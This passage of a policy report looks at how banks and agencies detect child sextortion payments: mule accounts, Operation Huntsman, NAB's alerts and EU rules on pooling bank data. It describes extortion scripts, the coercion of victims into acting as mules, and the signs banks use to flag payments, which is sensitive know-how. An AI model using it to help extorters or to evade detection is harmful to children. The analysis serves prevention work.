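FinCEN's evidence of AI in sextortion covers only the creation of images. FinCEN reports that when a target refuses to send anything explicit, some extorters now make a fake and threaten to publish it. Some build the fake from images they captured during a video chat. FinCEN does not say how many victims have reported fakes or what share of sextortion cases involve them.

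Targets could once protect themselves by not providing a sexual image. In the Delaware scheme, each victim had to join a video chat and expose himself. An extorter who fakes the image needs only an ordinary photograph of the target, and most teenagers have several online.

Whether the image is real makes little difference to the payment or to the law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to threaten to publish intimate images of someone, including AI fakes, without their consent, so an analyst who suspects sextortion does not need to determine whether the images are genuine. In the sale of synthetic images, by contrast, a bank may not know whether its customer is committing an offence.

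In the cases that have reached court, people did the other stages of the crime themselves. They found targets by reading profiles. Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two Nigerian brothers who extorted more than 100 people, bought hacked social media accounts and looked up where their victims lived, where they went to school and who their friends were. Software could gather the same details for thousands of people at once. FATF warned in 2025 that AI could do this, but that was a forecast, and payment records are not a good place to check whether it has come true.

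Automation would probably save extorters the most work in the conversation with the victim, because these conversations are short and follow a script, and the Delaware group allegedly held thousands of them. The language models available in 2026 can chat like a teenager in many languages, so the question is whether extorters can get one to do so for sextortion. A bank could not tell from a $30 payment whether a person or a program had asked for it. The companies that run the chat services and the AI models are in a position to know. FinCEN's notice doesn't mention chatbots, but this is weak evidence about whether extorters use them, since FinCEN drew on banks' reports, police information and published sources.

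Sextortion demands already follow a pattern that a program could copy. The extorter asks for a large sum, the victim says he has no money, and they bargain down to what he can find, sometimes by stealing from his parents. The Ogoshi brothers added collages that combined the explicit picture with images of the victim's school, family and friends. Image tools could now make these in seconds. A program could also bargain with far more victims at once than a person can.

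Extorters still need accounts in somebody's name to collect payments. In November 2024, FinCEN warned financial institutions about criminals using deepfakes against them. The warning concerned fraud in general, but deepfakes could also help extorters, because someone who can pass an identity check with an invented face has less need to borrow a real person's account.

### Which warning signs will last

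Automation will probably weaken signs based on the victim or the place, but leave most signs based on how the money moves intact. The judgements in the table are inferences from how the crime works, because they depend on changes that may not have happened yet.

| Sign | If extorters automate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The payer is a boy of 14 to 17 | Weaker | A fake can target anyone with a photograph |
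| The victim lives in an English-speaking country | Weaker | Software can write in other languages |
| The recipient is in a high-risk country | Weaker | A program can run anywhere, and many recipients are already American |
| The note contains a plea | Weaker | Extorters already dictate harmless notes |
| The payment is late at night | Little change | Teenagers are alone with their phones then |
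| Small, round payments to a stranger | Little change | Children still have little money |
| Several gift cards in a short time | Little change | The victim still has to buy them |
| Many small payments from strangers, quickly passed on | Stronger, while extorters use mules | More victims pay into each account |

The first two rows need some caution. Côte d'Ivoire is a French-speaking country, so scammers there could have targeted the French victims in the EconoTimes report without AI, and people have long run scams in Spanish and Italian. A wider spread of victims would be consistent with automation but would not prove it.

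A bank that looks mainly at teenage boys' accounts would also repeat the mistake that FINTRAC's indicators may encourage, and would be slow to notice if extorters using fakes began to target girls.

The last row is the most useful one for a payment firm. When a person runs the chat, a $10 payment is hardly worth an hour of bargaining. Running a program costs almost nothing, so an extorter could settle for very small sums from far more people. Each mule account would then receive more payments from more strangers per dollar, giving the rule that looks for this pattern more evidence.

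### Do mule accounts limit the crime?

On an optimistic view, automation cannot increase sextortion very much. Software can multiply the conversations, but every transfer still has to arrive in an account, and somebody has to recruit, pay and trust the account holder.

In an invented example of this limit, a ring has ten mule accounts, and the payment app closes each one after 60 payments. The ring can collect 600 payments before it needs new mules. If chatbots bring in 6,000 payments, it needs 100 accounts. If the app also starts closing accounts after 20 payments, the ring needs 300. People still have to do the recruiting, and each new mule is another person police can arrest and question.

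The fee supports this argument to some extent. Extorters would not give up a fifth of their income if usable accounts were easy to get, although part of the fee must pay for the mule's risk of prison. Diarra's plea counts against the argument because one mule went on to recruit others, so the supply of accounts can grow without the extorter in Abidjan doing anything.

FinCEN reports that extorters also force victims to collect money for them, which is a more troubling source of accounts. If the ring in the example forced one in every 60 paying victims to do this, it would replace its accounts as fast as the app closed them, however large it grew. The limit would then disappear, and the closed accounts would increasingly belong to children. Closing accounts after 20 payments would restore the limit unless the ring could coerce one paying victim in 20. FinCEN does not report how often extorters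 coerce victims this way, so it is unclear how close the real rate is to either figure.

An extorter paid in gift cards needs no receiving account, and can spend the codes or have a mule buy goods with them. Closing mule accounts more quickly may therefore push extorters towards the payments that banks see least. Cryptocurrency has a similar advantage, but it is harder for a 15-year-old to buy than a gift card, and its transactions are recorded on a ledger that firms such as TRM Labs can follow.

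The need for mule accounts probably slows the growth of sextortion by P2P payment, and how much depends mainly on how soon firms close the accounts. Australia's Operation Huntsman, which closed accounts in large numbers, offers some evidence on this.

Even a strict limit on accounts would restrict only the extorters' income. The Delaware group allegedly demanded $6.9 million, and much of that money never arrived, but victims received the same threats whether or not they paid. A human extorter whose accounts keep closing may give up because his hours no longer earn him anything. A program that costs almost nothing to run could keep threatening children even if only one in a thousand paid.

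## Australia's Operation Huntsman against sextortion accounts

In June 2022 the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and AUSTRAC began Operation Huntsman, an effort to close the accounts that extorters used to collect money from Australian children. The extorters worked mostly from abroad, but many of the accounts were in Australia, where a bank can close one without waiting for a foreign arrest or an extradition. Police run the operation with the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation (ACCCE), a police-led body that receives reports of online abuse from the public, government agencies and organisations abroad.

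### Accounts within reach

According to AUSTRAC, mules with Australian accounts received victims' payments and sent the money to syndicates overseas. A boy in Brisbane who sent A$50 to such an account made a domestic payment, which his bank had to report only if it became suspicious. But banks have to report every international transfer, so if the mule sent the money on that way, AUSTRAC already had a record of half its route, and a victim's statement could show what the money was for.

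The agencies have not explained how they traced the accounts, though the AFP mentions police intelligence, covert officers working online and AUSTRAC's analysis. It describes the result as "disruptive action" against account holders and does not say how many people, if any, were charged. Closing an account is much quicker than prosecuting its owner and needs less evidence.

Huntsman could affect only payments into accounts, not gift cards or gaming credit. There is no published figure for the share of victims' money that went through Australian mules, or for how many of the mules were adults.

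### Counting the closures

Within months of starting, the operation had closed more than 500 bank, financial services and cryptocurrency accounts run by just over 100 people. That is about five accounts each, so closing only one would often have left a mule with several others. The agencies were also seeking details of more than 1,000 other accounts.

The number of closed accounts had passed 1,800 by September 2024, according to the AFP's *Promising results as sextortion reports drop but concern for children remains*. This is hard to reconcile with ACCCE's *2022-23 Highlights* (2023), which credits Huntsman with having "disrupted" thousands of accounts by June 2023, though that figure may include accounts that banks restricted or investigated but did not close. No later total has been found. ICMEC Australia was still using the 1,800 figure in July 2026, and AUSTRAC gave no new count when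 it described the operation as continuing that September.

Huntsman's roughly 67 account closures a month were a small part of the banks' work against mule accounts. Australia's four largest banks flagged or closed thousands of suspected mule accounts in a single financial year, according to iTnews' *Australia's Big 4 banks 'exit' thousands of suspected mule accounts*. Those accounts were linked to all kinds of scams.

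ACCCE received about 4,800 reports of child sextortion between mid-2022 and mid-2024. The AFP has estimated that fewer than a quarter of child victims report to police, while another police estimate, reported in The Nightly, is one in ten. Those rates would mean roughly 19,000 to 48,000 victims, or 11 to 26 for every closed account. This estimate includes children who paid by gift card or did not pay, and leaves out adults who paid into the same accounts. If it is roughly right, the operation closed accounts often enough to be a real nuisance to extorters, though nobody knows how many accounts stayed open.

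### National Australia Bank's daily alerts

Huntsman deals with the accounts that receive the money. In 2023 National Australia Bank (NAB), one of the country's four largest banks, began looking for the children who send it. Its staff added rules to the bank's existing fraud-detection software to pick out likely child victims. According to NAB's *Leading the fight against sextortion* (2024), investigators review the alerts daily, close the ones that look harmless and pass the others to the team that handles police requests. That team refers likely victims to ACCCE, and police then telephone the child.

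The alerts are mainly for children who have told nobody. In one case FATF describes, a boy used up his money late one night by paying several new payees. NAB referred him to ACCCE within a few hours of the transfers. The extorters were still pressing him while he spoke with police. The officer talked to the boy and his mother, confirmed the extortion and reported the extorter's social media account for removal.

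FATF lists other signs that such rules could use. Victims usually pay between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., and the first payment is generally under €250. Several payments go to the same person over a short period and then stop. A victim may also leave out the payee's name or enter one that does not match the account, perhaps because he knows only the false name used in the chat.

FATF calls the alerts a proven method and says the boy's case was not isolated. But neither FATF nor NAB has published the number of alerts, the number of referrals or the share that were correct, so the alerts' precision is not publicly known. NAB may well know it, because ACCCE reports back on the children it calls.

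Banks could probably manage the work of reviewing alerts. If ACCCE's 93 reports a month in early 2024 came from one victim in ten, there were about 930 child victims a month nationally. A bank with a sixth of teenagers' accounts would have about five victims a day among its customers, and fewer who paid by transfer. Its staff could review 50 alerts a day to find them, so a rule that was right only one time in ten would still be useful.

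In December 2024 NAB said it was the only Australian bank with such alerts, so a child who banked elsewhere had to report the crime or rely on someone else noticing it. Cyber Daily has since described ANZ, another of the four largest banks, as a partner of the AFP against sextortion, but it is unclear whether ANZ or any other bank has introduced similar alerts.

### 590 euros in 63 minutes

FATF's Dutch case shows how little time a bank may have to act. A boy whom FATF calls A.T. sent naked pictures of himself to a stranger he had been chatting with. The stranger sent back a screenshot of them and demanded money through Tikkie, a Dutch app for sending payment requests over WhatsApp. A.T. immediately paid the first request, for €100, which revealed the name on his bank account to the extorter. More requests followed. When A.T. said he had no money left, the extorter made him send screenshots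 of his transactions, which showed that this was untrue. In 63 minutes he paid €590 into two accounts.

FATF says that NAB's staff sort the alerts each business day. If he had banked with NAB and made his payments between 9 p.m. and shortly after 10 p.m. on a Friday, staff would have seen his alert on Monday morning, about 59 hours after the last payment. From Monday to Thursday, the wait would have been about 11 hours. The software may flag the pattern almost at once, but most victims pay outside the hours when staff check the alerts.

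A call the next morning would have saved the €590 only if the money was still in the receiving accounts. But extorters keep demanding money until the victim blocks them, according to the AFP, so the call could have prevented much of what often follows. A call also reaches a child who may be thinking of harming himself, which is the main reason NAB gives for acting quickly. The next morning is too late, though, for a child in danger that night.

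Another Dutch boy, A.S., lost ten times as much. The extorter first asked him for €1, and the payment revealed his name and led to his Facebook page. Further requests, from €50 to several hundred euros, cost him €5,900. The extorter then made him send a picture of his bank balance, which showed €600, and told him to spend it on prepaid phone cards and send the codes. FATF does not say how long this took. If it went on for more than a day, a call the next morning might have saved a good part of his money.

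Only an automatic hold could have helped A.T. during the 63 minutes. Even if his bank had stopped the second payment, he would still have lost the first €100, and the extorter would still have known whom to threaten because the first payment revealed his name.

### Why did the reports fall?

Police have presented a fall in reports as evidence that their measures work. ACCCE received an average of 300 reports of child sextortion a month in 2023 and 93 a month in the first half of 2024. The AFP attributed the fall to public awareness and its work with AUSTRAC and the banks. In a later announcement, *International operation results in arrest of 22 men in Nigeria for sextortion*, the AFP also credited the 22 arrests in Nigeria, which came from an FBI-led operation called Artemis.

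Sextortion reports began to fall earlier than the annual figures suggest. ACCCE received 1,554 in the year to June 2024, including 560 in the first half of 2024. That leaves 994 for the second half of 2023, or about 170 a month. For 2023 to average 300 a month, the first half must have averaged about 430.

The table lists these figures alongside reports to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which come mostly from adults. The eSafety figures for early 2022 and 2023 come from an undated Australian Mutual Bank article that appears to be from 2023. The 2025 figures come from The Daily Aus' *Men made 86% of sextortion reports to eSafety in 2025* and Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026).

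| Period | Reports a month to ACCCE (children) | Reports a month to eSafety (all ages) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 100 | Just under 200 (January to March) |
| January to June 2023 | About 430 | Over 560 (January to March) |
| July to December 2023 | About 170 | None found |
| January to June 2024 | 93 | None found |
| January to June 2025 | None found | About 220 |
| July to December 2025 | None found | Over 330 |

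The best evidence that the account closures worked is that, according to the AFP, extorters regularly complained to one another online about how hard it was to get money out of young Australians. Losing accounts could explain these complaints, but so could targets learning not to pay, and police have not published the messages. Huntsman had closed more than 500 accounts before the end of 2022, yet reports of sextortion then rose to about four times their 2022 level, so the first closures, at least, were not enough to hold the crime back.

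The AFP says that reports fell immediately after the arrest phase of Artemis in Nigeria ended in "early 2023". This is hard to reconcile with an average of 430 reports a month in the first half of that year. If reports had dropped to 170 a month from April, the first three months must have averaged about 700, seven times the 2022 level. That is possible, but a later end to the arrests would fit the figures better. The AFP has already corrected another error in the same announcement, which wrongly attributed to Artemis two arrests over the suicide of a 16-year-old boy in New South Wales.

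American figures also suggest that the arrests were not the main cause of the drop in Australia. Many of the network's victims were in North America, so the arrests should have reduced reports there as well, but the FBI's broad count of extortion rose 59 percent in 2024. Reports involving children could still have fallen within that total, but the rise makes a cause specific to Australia, such as the closures or the publicity, more plausible.

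In the year to June 2023, just before the fall in reports, ACCCE ran an awareness campaign. It sent 10,405 posters to police stations and 3,545 letters to high schools, and people downloaded its advice kit for victims 5,086 times. The campaign could have reduced reports, because a boy who recognises the trick may never send a picture, or increased them, because a boy who learns that police will help him may report a threat he would otherwise have hidden.

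Social media platforms can remove extorters' accounts before they reach a child. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, joined ACCCE in an awareness campaign, according to AAP, but no count was found of the accounts it removed for targeting Australian children. In 2026, the eSafety commissioner still found significant gaps. Some platforms were not using software that recognises extorters' scripts, and some gave users no clear way to report the crime.

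Reports can fall even if the number of victims stays the same. If the share of child victims who reported had dropped from a quarter to a tenth, 300 reports a month would have become 120 with the same number of victims, which would explain most of the apparent improvement. These shares are the two police estimates mentioned earlier, and they probably differ because of their methods, not because children's behaviour changed. But they show how much the result depends on the reporting rate, which nobody has measured well. The Paypers reports that scam reports to Westpac from customers under 18 almost quadrupled after 2022. These cover every type of scam, so they do not directly contradict ACCCE's figures, but they are a reason not to rely on one agency's count.

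The size of the rise before the fall is also uncertain. The AFP described the 2022 level as a 100-fold increase on the previous year, which would mean about one report a month in 2021. AUSTRAC described it as a 100 percent increase, which would mean about 50 a month.

Reports to eSafety were also high in early 2023 and much lower two years later. Letters to schools probably had little effect on men in their twenties, so this fall is some evidence of a cause that affected victims of all ages, such as fewer usable accounts, fewer active extorters or extorters turning to other countries. But the decline did not last, as reports rose by about half between the first and second halves of 2025, while Huntsman was still running. The regulator also found that extorters were increasingly targeting younger teenagers.

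No ACCCE figure for child sextortion after June 2024 has been found. ACCCE's *41 per cent jump in online child sexual exploitation reports* (2025) gives 82,764 reports for the year to June 2025, up from 58,503, but these cover every kind of online child exploitation and come mainly from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so they don't show whether more boys were being extorted. A survey by eSafety and the Australian Institute of Criminology, cited by Xinhua, found that 11.3 percent of Australians aged 16 to 18 had experienced sexual extortion at some time. That would be roughly 100,000 people, and police hear from only a small fraction of them. Some of the extorters will have wanted images, not money.

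The closures probably contributed to the fall, but published figures do not show how much. AUSTRAC could narrow it down by publishing monthly figures on how victims paid. If closures caused most of the fall, bank transfers to extorters should have dropped while gift card payments held steady or rose, whereas both should have dropped together if boys had learned to refuse to pay.

### When the mule is a victim

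Some of the accounts that Huntsman targets may belong to children. AUSTRAC says that extorters sometimes use victims who cannot pay as money mules, and FATF calls this common. Neither gives a number, and no one has published how many of the 1,800 closed accounts belonged to victims. The early average of five accounts per person suggests that many of the holders were experienced mules, since a 15-year-old victim is unlikely to run five accounts. A sizeable minority could still have been children.

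Closing a coerced child's account protects the next victim, because the extorter has to find another account for the payment. But the child may lose the account that receives his wages from a weekend job, and another bank may refuse him if it learns why. He also loses his only means of satisfying the extorter, who still has the pictures and may start threatening him again. Bendigo Bank says victims often fear prosecution. An unexplained closure letter would seem to confirm that fear and could make him less likely to ask for help.

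Banks can sometimes tell a coerced child from a willing money mule. A coerced child's account may show a burst of night-time payments to strangers, then, days or weeks later, incoming money from other strangers. A bank with alerts like NAB's could check whether it had flagged the child as a victim before treating him as a mule. This check fails if the extorter has told him to open an account at another bank, which can see only a new account in a teenager's name receiving and forwarding small sums.

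A bank could block outgoing payments instead of closing the account, and ask ACCCE to contact the holder. This would stop the stolen money from moving and let a child keep his account while police found out who was controlling it. It would also give an adult mule more time to react, so the bank would need to limit it to young customers. AUSTRAC now says Huntsman targets mules and also supports the identification and safety of victims, but it has not published any rule for deciding whether an account holder is a mule or a victim.

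### A call from the police

A boy who has paid to keep a secret may not want help that reveals it. The extorter has power over him because he fears that his parents and friends will find out, and Bendigo Bank notes that victims often expect punishment at home. In the NAB case, police spoke to both the boy and his mother. FATF does not say whether he had agreed to them speaking to her. It may have been the best thing for him, because the extorter could no longer threaten to tell her.

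Other families are less safe. A boy who is gay and has not told his parents might be more afraid of them than of the extorter. Police cannot learn this from bank data, so the officer who calls needs to talk to the child alone first and find out what he fears. If there is an immediate risk of suicide, telling an adult who can stay with him may matter more than his wish for secrecy.

A blackmailed child also has good reason to doubt an unexpected call from someone claiming to be a police officer, since scammers who prey on extortion victims pose as police too. In the NAB case, the boy had already spoken to the bank about the payments, which may have made the call easier to believe. ICMEC Australia wants banks to train the staff who answer phones and online chats, because a distressed young customer may contact them before knowing how to describe what is happening.

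A false alarm does more harm under this arrangement than in the earlier example of a payment app's message. A teenager who spent his savings on concert tickets at midnight could have his name and transactions passed to a child exploitation unit, and might have to explain a police call to his parents. NAB's staff review the alerts to avoid this, but outsiders can't tell how often they succeed because there are no published figures.

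Instead of calling, the bank could first send a message in its app with a link to Kids Helpline, a free and confidential counselling service. A teenager who isn't being extorted could dismiss it, and a victim could choose whom to tell. But a boy whose extorter is monitoring his balance through screenshots and has told him to keep quiet may dismiss it too. If his account has gone from several hundred dollars to nothing overnight, an unwelcome call is a smaller risk than a message he may ignore.

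## Pooling bank data and the limits set by privacy

A bank trying to tell whether a teenager is a willing money mule or a coerced victim can check only its own records. If the teenager paid the extorter from an account at another bank, it cannot see those payments. Buyers of abuse benefit from the same gap, since FATF finds that offenders move easily between financial institutions, which makes it hard for any one institution to get an accurate view of a facilitator. A buyer's records can be split between companies even if the buyer isn't trying to hide anything, because many people keep their wages at one bank and use another company's card or payment app.

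When banks share indicators, as in Project Shadow, each bank learns what to look for but does not see a customer's payments through other banks. Banks in Australia and the Netherlands have gone further and analysed their customers' transactions together. The Australian exercises continue, but the Dutch banks ended their project after EU legislators agreed rules that it could not meet.

### Ten people in three days

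In November 2025, analysts from eight banks spent three days with AUSTRAC's child exploitation specialists, looking for adults who buy sexual images that Australian children have made of themselves. AUSTRAC ran the exercise through the Fintel Alliance, its partnership with banks and government agencies. The eight banks included the country's four largest, among them Westpac. The analysts applied a new typology to the combined data and found ten people whose payments suggested they were buying these images. AUSTRAC passed their details to ACCCE and to state taskforces against child exploitation.

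Pooling matters more for this crime than for payments to the Philippines, because AUSTRAC holds records of international transfers but not of most domestic ones. Suppose a man sends A$40 to each of three 15-year-old girls who bank with different companies. His own bank sees three small payments but does not know the girls' ages, because they are other banks' customers. Each girl's bank knows her age but sees only one payment from him. The banks can see that an adult is paying several children only if they combine their records. Even then, the payments could be innocent, for example if he is a music teacher refunding cancelled lessons.

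AUSTRAC has not said how many customers' payments the analysts examined, and the strength of the privacy objections depends heavily on that number. If the banks searched the accounts of 10 million people, they referred one in a million, but if they began with 200 customers who had already been reported, they referred one in 20 and hardly affected anyone else's privacy. AUSTRAC described the ten people referred as "of significant interest", which suggests that the analysts chose them from a longer list. It did not say how long the list was or what happened to the data on everyone else.

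It is also unclear what became of the ten. In September 2026, ten months after the exercise, AUSTRAC again described them as referrals and mentioned no arrests. This does not show that the referrals failed, because investigations can take longer than that and police often say nothing until they bring charges. But the precision of the new typology remains unknown. AUSTRAC has also not reported whether anyone contacted the children who received the money.

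The November exercise was the third of its kind. Between exercises, each bank monitors only its own customers, so this approach is far too slow for detecting sextortion.

### A week in Jakarta

In 2026 AUSTRAC used the same format abroad, when its staff spent a week in Jakarta with PPATK, the Indonesian FIU. The FIUs of New Zealand and Malaysia supported the work. AUSTRAC can see who sends money from Australia and PPATK can see who receives it in Indonesia, so together they can trace a payment from sender to recipient. The partners also compared trends, including the use of cryptocurrency and AI-generated material.

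During the week, AUSTRAC quoted its acting chief executive, Katie Miller, as saying that "we're analysing more than 120 persons of interest", but the September announcement says that the partners identified more than 120 people as a result of the week. The earlier statement is probably more accurate, which would mean that the agencies brought most of the 120 names with them. How many new suspects they found is unknown. AUSTRAC planned a follow-up in Brisbane for late September, but no results from it are known.

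The work in Jakarta raises fewer privacy problems than the November exercise. The agencies were comparing intelligence about people they already knew about, and AUSTRAC mentions no bank taking part. But this approach is unlikely to find a buyer whom none of the agencies had noticed.

### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

In July 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and De Volksbank set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to look for financial crime in their combined data. Siegers (2024), in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, describes the project from inside the company. For a pilot, the banks had pooled a year's worth of transactions. They wanted to replace their five screening models with one and share the names of companies they suspected, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. They also hoped to move from single batches of data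 to sharing "as real-time as possible", which the Australian exercises do not attempt.

According to PONT Data&Privacy, TMNL said that it replaced identifying details with codes, and it monitored only business customers. It therefore could not have found a man paying for abuse from his private account, or a boy paying an extorter. The project provides much evidence about the law on pooling but almost none about how well pooling detects child exploitation.

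The Dutch government's bill would have gone much further, letting banks jointly monitor all their customers' transactions except private individuals' transactions under €100. *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, a comparison attached to the government's answers to parliament, sets out these terms. The exemption would have kept many everyday purchases out of the database, but also most payments for live-streamed abuse. In the study by Brown and colleagues, three-quarters of the payments to arrested facilitators were A$170 or less, which is roughly €100. A safeguard based on payment size therefore also protects buyers of abuse, whose payments are often as small as everyday purchases.

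The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opposed the plan from the start. In March 2020 it found the intrusion disproportionate to the aim and advised the government to resolve this objection or not proceed (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). In October 2022 it said the bill would "open the door to unprecedented mass surveillance" and called the system "a banking dragnet", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause ‘unprecedented mass surveillance’* (2022). A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, noted in a debate that the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had also recommended dropping joint monitoring.

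The Dutch government wanted each member state to decide how much its banks could share. The European Commission feared that financial firms would move to whichever country gave them the widest powers. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, no other member state expressly wanted to keep the national option, and EU negotiators replaced it with a single rule for the whole EU.

On 25 February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL could not continue in its existing form, because the new regulation would allow joint investigations only under strict conditions (summarised in Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). Three days later the campaign group Human Rights in Finance.EU asked the Dutch central bank to act against the five banks, arguing that they were already breaking Dutch law by outsourcing their monitoring to TMNL (*In gebreke stelling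 en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB*, 2024). The central bank had supported TMNL when it began. By April the group was complaining that the central bank had not started to deal with the request. In July the banks decided to wind TMNL down and look for a model that would fit the new regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). They did so three years before the regulation's rules on sharing take effect.

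### What EU law will allow from July 2027

While the regulation was under negotiation, member states' governments proposed broad powers for firms to share customer data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, asked the legislators to leave them out. The EDPB (2023) argued that fighting crime is a public task, and that limits on what banks pass to the authorities protect individuals. It said that pooling data among banks would lead to "mass surveillance by private entities". It also objected that nobody had tested whether sharing would work or whether something less intrusive would work just as well. The Commission's assessment of its own proposal did not cover the powers because the governments added them later.

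The legislators kept the idea but narrowed it. Article 75 of the regulation, the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), lets banks and other firms with AML duties form partnerships, including across borders, and authorities can join them. Members may share customers' identities, transactions, risk assessments and the suspicions they have reported, but only for certain customers, chiefly those who present a higher risk and those whose risk a firm needs more information to judge.

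Before a partnership starts, supervisors must check its procedures and, where relevant, consult the privacy regulators. A member that receives a warning about a customer must make its own assessment before turning the customer away, and must record that the information came from the partnership. Members need the FIU's agreement to share a suspicion they have reported. They may share the output of AI or other algorithms only if people have adequately overseen the process.

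The restriction to certain customers matters most for child exploitation. Article 75 ties "higher risk" to the official risk assessments of the EU and its member states. FATF found that such assessments often overlook crimes with small proceeds, so banks in a country whose assessment omits child exploitation may be unsure whether they can share data on a suspected buyer. The provision for customers who need further checks could let a bank that notices an odd run of payments ask other banks what they see. But if a buyer's payments look ordinary at each of his banks, none of them would have a reason to ask, even though only pooled data could reveal him.

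Some of this may become clearer before the rules apply on 10 July 2027. The EDPB and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority are writing joint guidelines and plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also wants evidence that the new powers work. Its *Implementation of anti-money laundering legislation only justified if proven effective* (2026) calls for the law implementing the EU rules to require an evaluation. Article 75 requires an independent audit of a partnership only when supervisors consider it necessary.

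### Five legal routes

Other countries set different limits. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act of 2001 lets American firms share information, and Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* calls it the "gold standard". In April 2024 Singapore's central bank opened COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks exchange warnings. Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects firms that share information about economic crime from claims that they breached a customer's confidentiality.

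| Route | What firms can share | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Fintel Alliance | Transaction data, in joint exercises | AUSTRAC and the participating banks | Tipping-off offence; AUSTRAC has described no others for the November exercise |
| EU: Article 75 | Identity, transactions, risk and suspicions, for certain customers | Firms, once supervisors have checked the partnership | Each firm's own assessment; the FIU's consent to share suspicions |
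| United States: section 314(b) | Information on customers and transactions | Each firm, after notifying FinCEN | Money laundering and terrorist financing only; SARs stay secret |
| Singapore: COSMIC | Details of customers who show several warning signs | Participating banks | Misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons proliferation |
| United Kingdom: 2023 Act | Customer information relevant to economic crime | Each firm, on request or after acting against the customer | Data protection law still applies |

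The American and British routes suit a bank that already suspects someone and wants to question or warn another bank, but they are less likely to reveal a buyer whom nobody suspects. COSMIC, like TMNL, concentrates on business customers because large-scale laundering usually needs companies. We found no published results on child exploitation from the American, British or Singaporean routes, so the ten Australian referrals are the only direct evidence we have of what pooling banks' data can do against this crime.

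### The case against pooling

A pool has to process the lawful payments of a great many people to find a few buyers, and those people cannot reasonably opt out because few adults can manage without a bank account. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argued that the existing AML rules already intrude deeply on privacy and that the Dutch bill would add to them. It also argued that the bill failed the tests the EU's highest court had set in cases on telephone records and air passengers' data. The NVB, the Dutch banking association, has acknowledged that the present checks make many customers feel watched and lead to too few visible arrests and seizures.

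Searching for this crime also means drawing conclusions about people's sex lives. One bank might see only a customer's spending on a dating site, another his transfers to a woman in Cebu and a third his hotel booking. Pooling would combine all three in one profile, whether he was an offender or the woman's fiancé. Pooling could also reveal that a married man is gay, or that a woman earns money as a webcam performer. EU law gives special protection to data about a person's sex life, religion or politics. The EDPB concluded that the governments' proposal had too few safeguards to justify using any such data.

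Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct once several banks share them. An innocent customer who loses his account can usually open one elsewhere, but if banks exchange suspicions, the next one may also refuse him without saying why. The EDPB warned that people could lose access to current accounts, payments and credit, and noted that FATF itself had said in 2022 that data sharing could make this exclusion worse. According to Vixio's *A Disproportionate Negative Impact*, the board also objected to firms handling allegations about people who had not been convicted.

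Shared warnings can also spread a mistake. If one bank wrongly reports a customer and warns a second bank, which reports him because of the warning, the FIU receives two reports that seem to confirm each other but rest on the same mistake. Article 75 forbids firms to rely solely on a partner's information, but a nervous compliance officer can meet that rule by adding a very brief assessment of his own.

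People may also accept a pool because it protects children and then find the authorities using it for something else. Article 75 covers money laundering, terrorist financing and all the crimes that generate money to launder, which under EU law include tax crimes. Police can request information from a partnership, subject to whatever authorisation national law requires. AUSTRAC has said it will apply the lessons of the November exercise to all types of financial crime. Although this means reusing the method rather than the data, it shows how easily a technique built for one crime can spread to others.

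These objections are much stronger against a permanent pool of everyone's transactions, such as the Dutch bill proposed, than against a three-day search that starts from a short list of suspects and deletes everything else afterwards. AUSTRAC could answer many of them without helping offenders by publishing how many customers each exercise covers, how long it keeps the data and how many referrals turn out to be mistaken.

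### The four lost years

FATF argues for sharing information because few victims report these crimes, which means banks and social media companies may hold the only early evidence. It says authorities share this information incompletely even within one country, sometimes because bank regulators and child protection police have never worked together. It also wants any exchange to stay within the law and respect privacy.

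FATF's starkest example is a buyer who went on commissioning abuse for four years while his own country held intelligence that it was not allowed to use. FATF also describes cases in which restrictions, such as a ban on using the intelligence in court, prevented police from opening an investigation. It contrasts these failures with the British case Operation O. The National Crime Agency started with an intelligence package of payments, images and chat messages, and identified a buyer in Britain. It then worked with the Philippine authorities to find more facilitators, and several children reached safety as a direct result.

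The four-year case strongly supports sharing intelligence, but not pooling bank data. The authorities already knew who the man was and whom he was paying, so searching other customers' accounts would have added nothing essential. The obstacle was a restriction a foreign authority had placed on its own intelligence, and FATF does not say that privacy law was the reason. The authority may have been protecting an informant or its own investigation.

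The EDPB's position would not have prevented the man's arrest, because the EDPB wanted public authorities rather than banks to handle information about possible offences, and public authorities held the information in this case. A narrower rule could deal with such cases by requiring an authority that restricts intelligence about a suspected child abuser to answer a request for its release within a few days, and requiring a senior official to approve any refusal.

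Social media companies share data in a way that falls between these two. Through a programme called Lantern, they send one another signals about accounts that have broken their rules on child abuse, and each company then checks its own service. FATF stresses that a signal is not proof. Banks could do something similar with accounts that collect money from extortion victims. Mules often hold accounts at several banks, so a bank that closes one has good reason to warn the others. It could share a name and an account number without exposing any other customer's payments.

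Even this limited kind of sharing could hurt victims. FATF reports that the money mules in Operation Huntsman were often vulnerable people, including some victims of long-running romance scams. A woman who forwarded money for a man she expected to marry might lose five accounts in a week. The EU's requirement that each bank make its own assessment would help her only if the second bank asked her what had happened instead of copying the first bank's decision.
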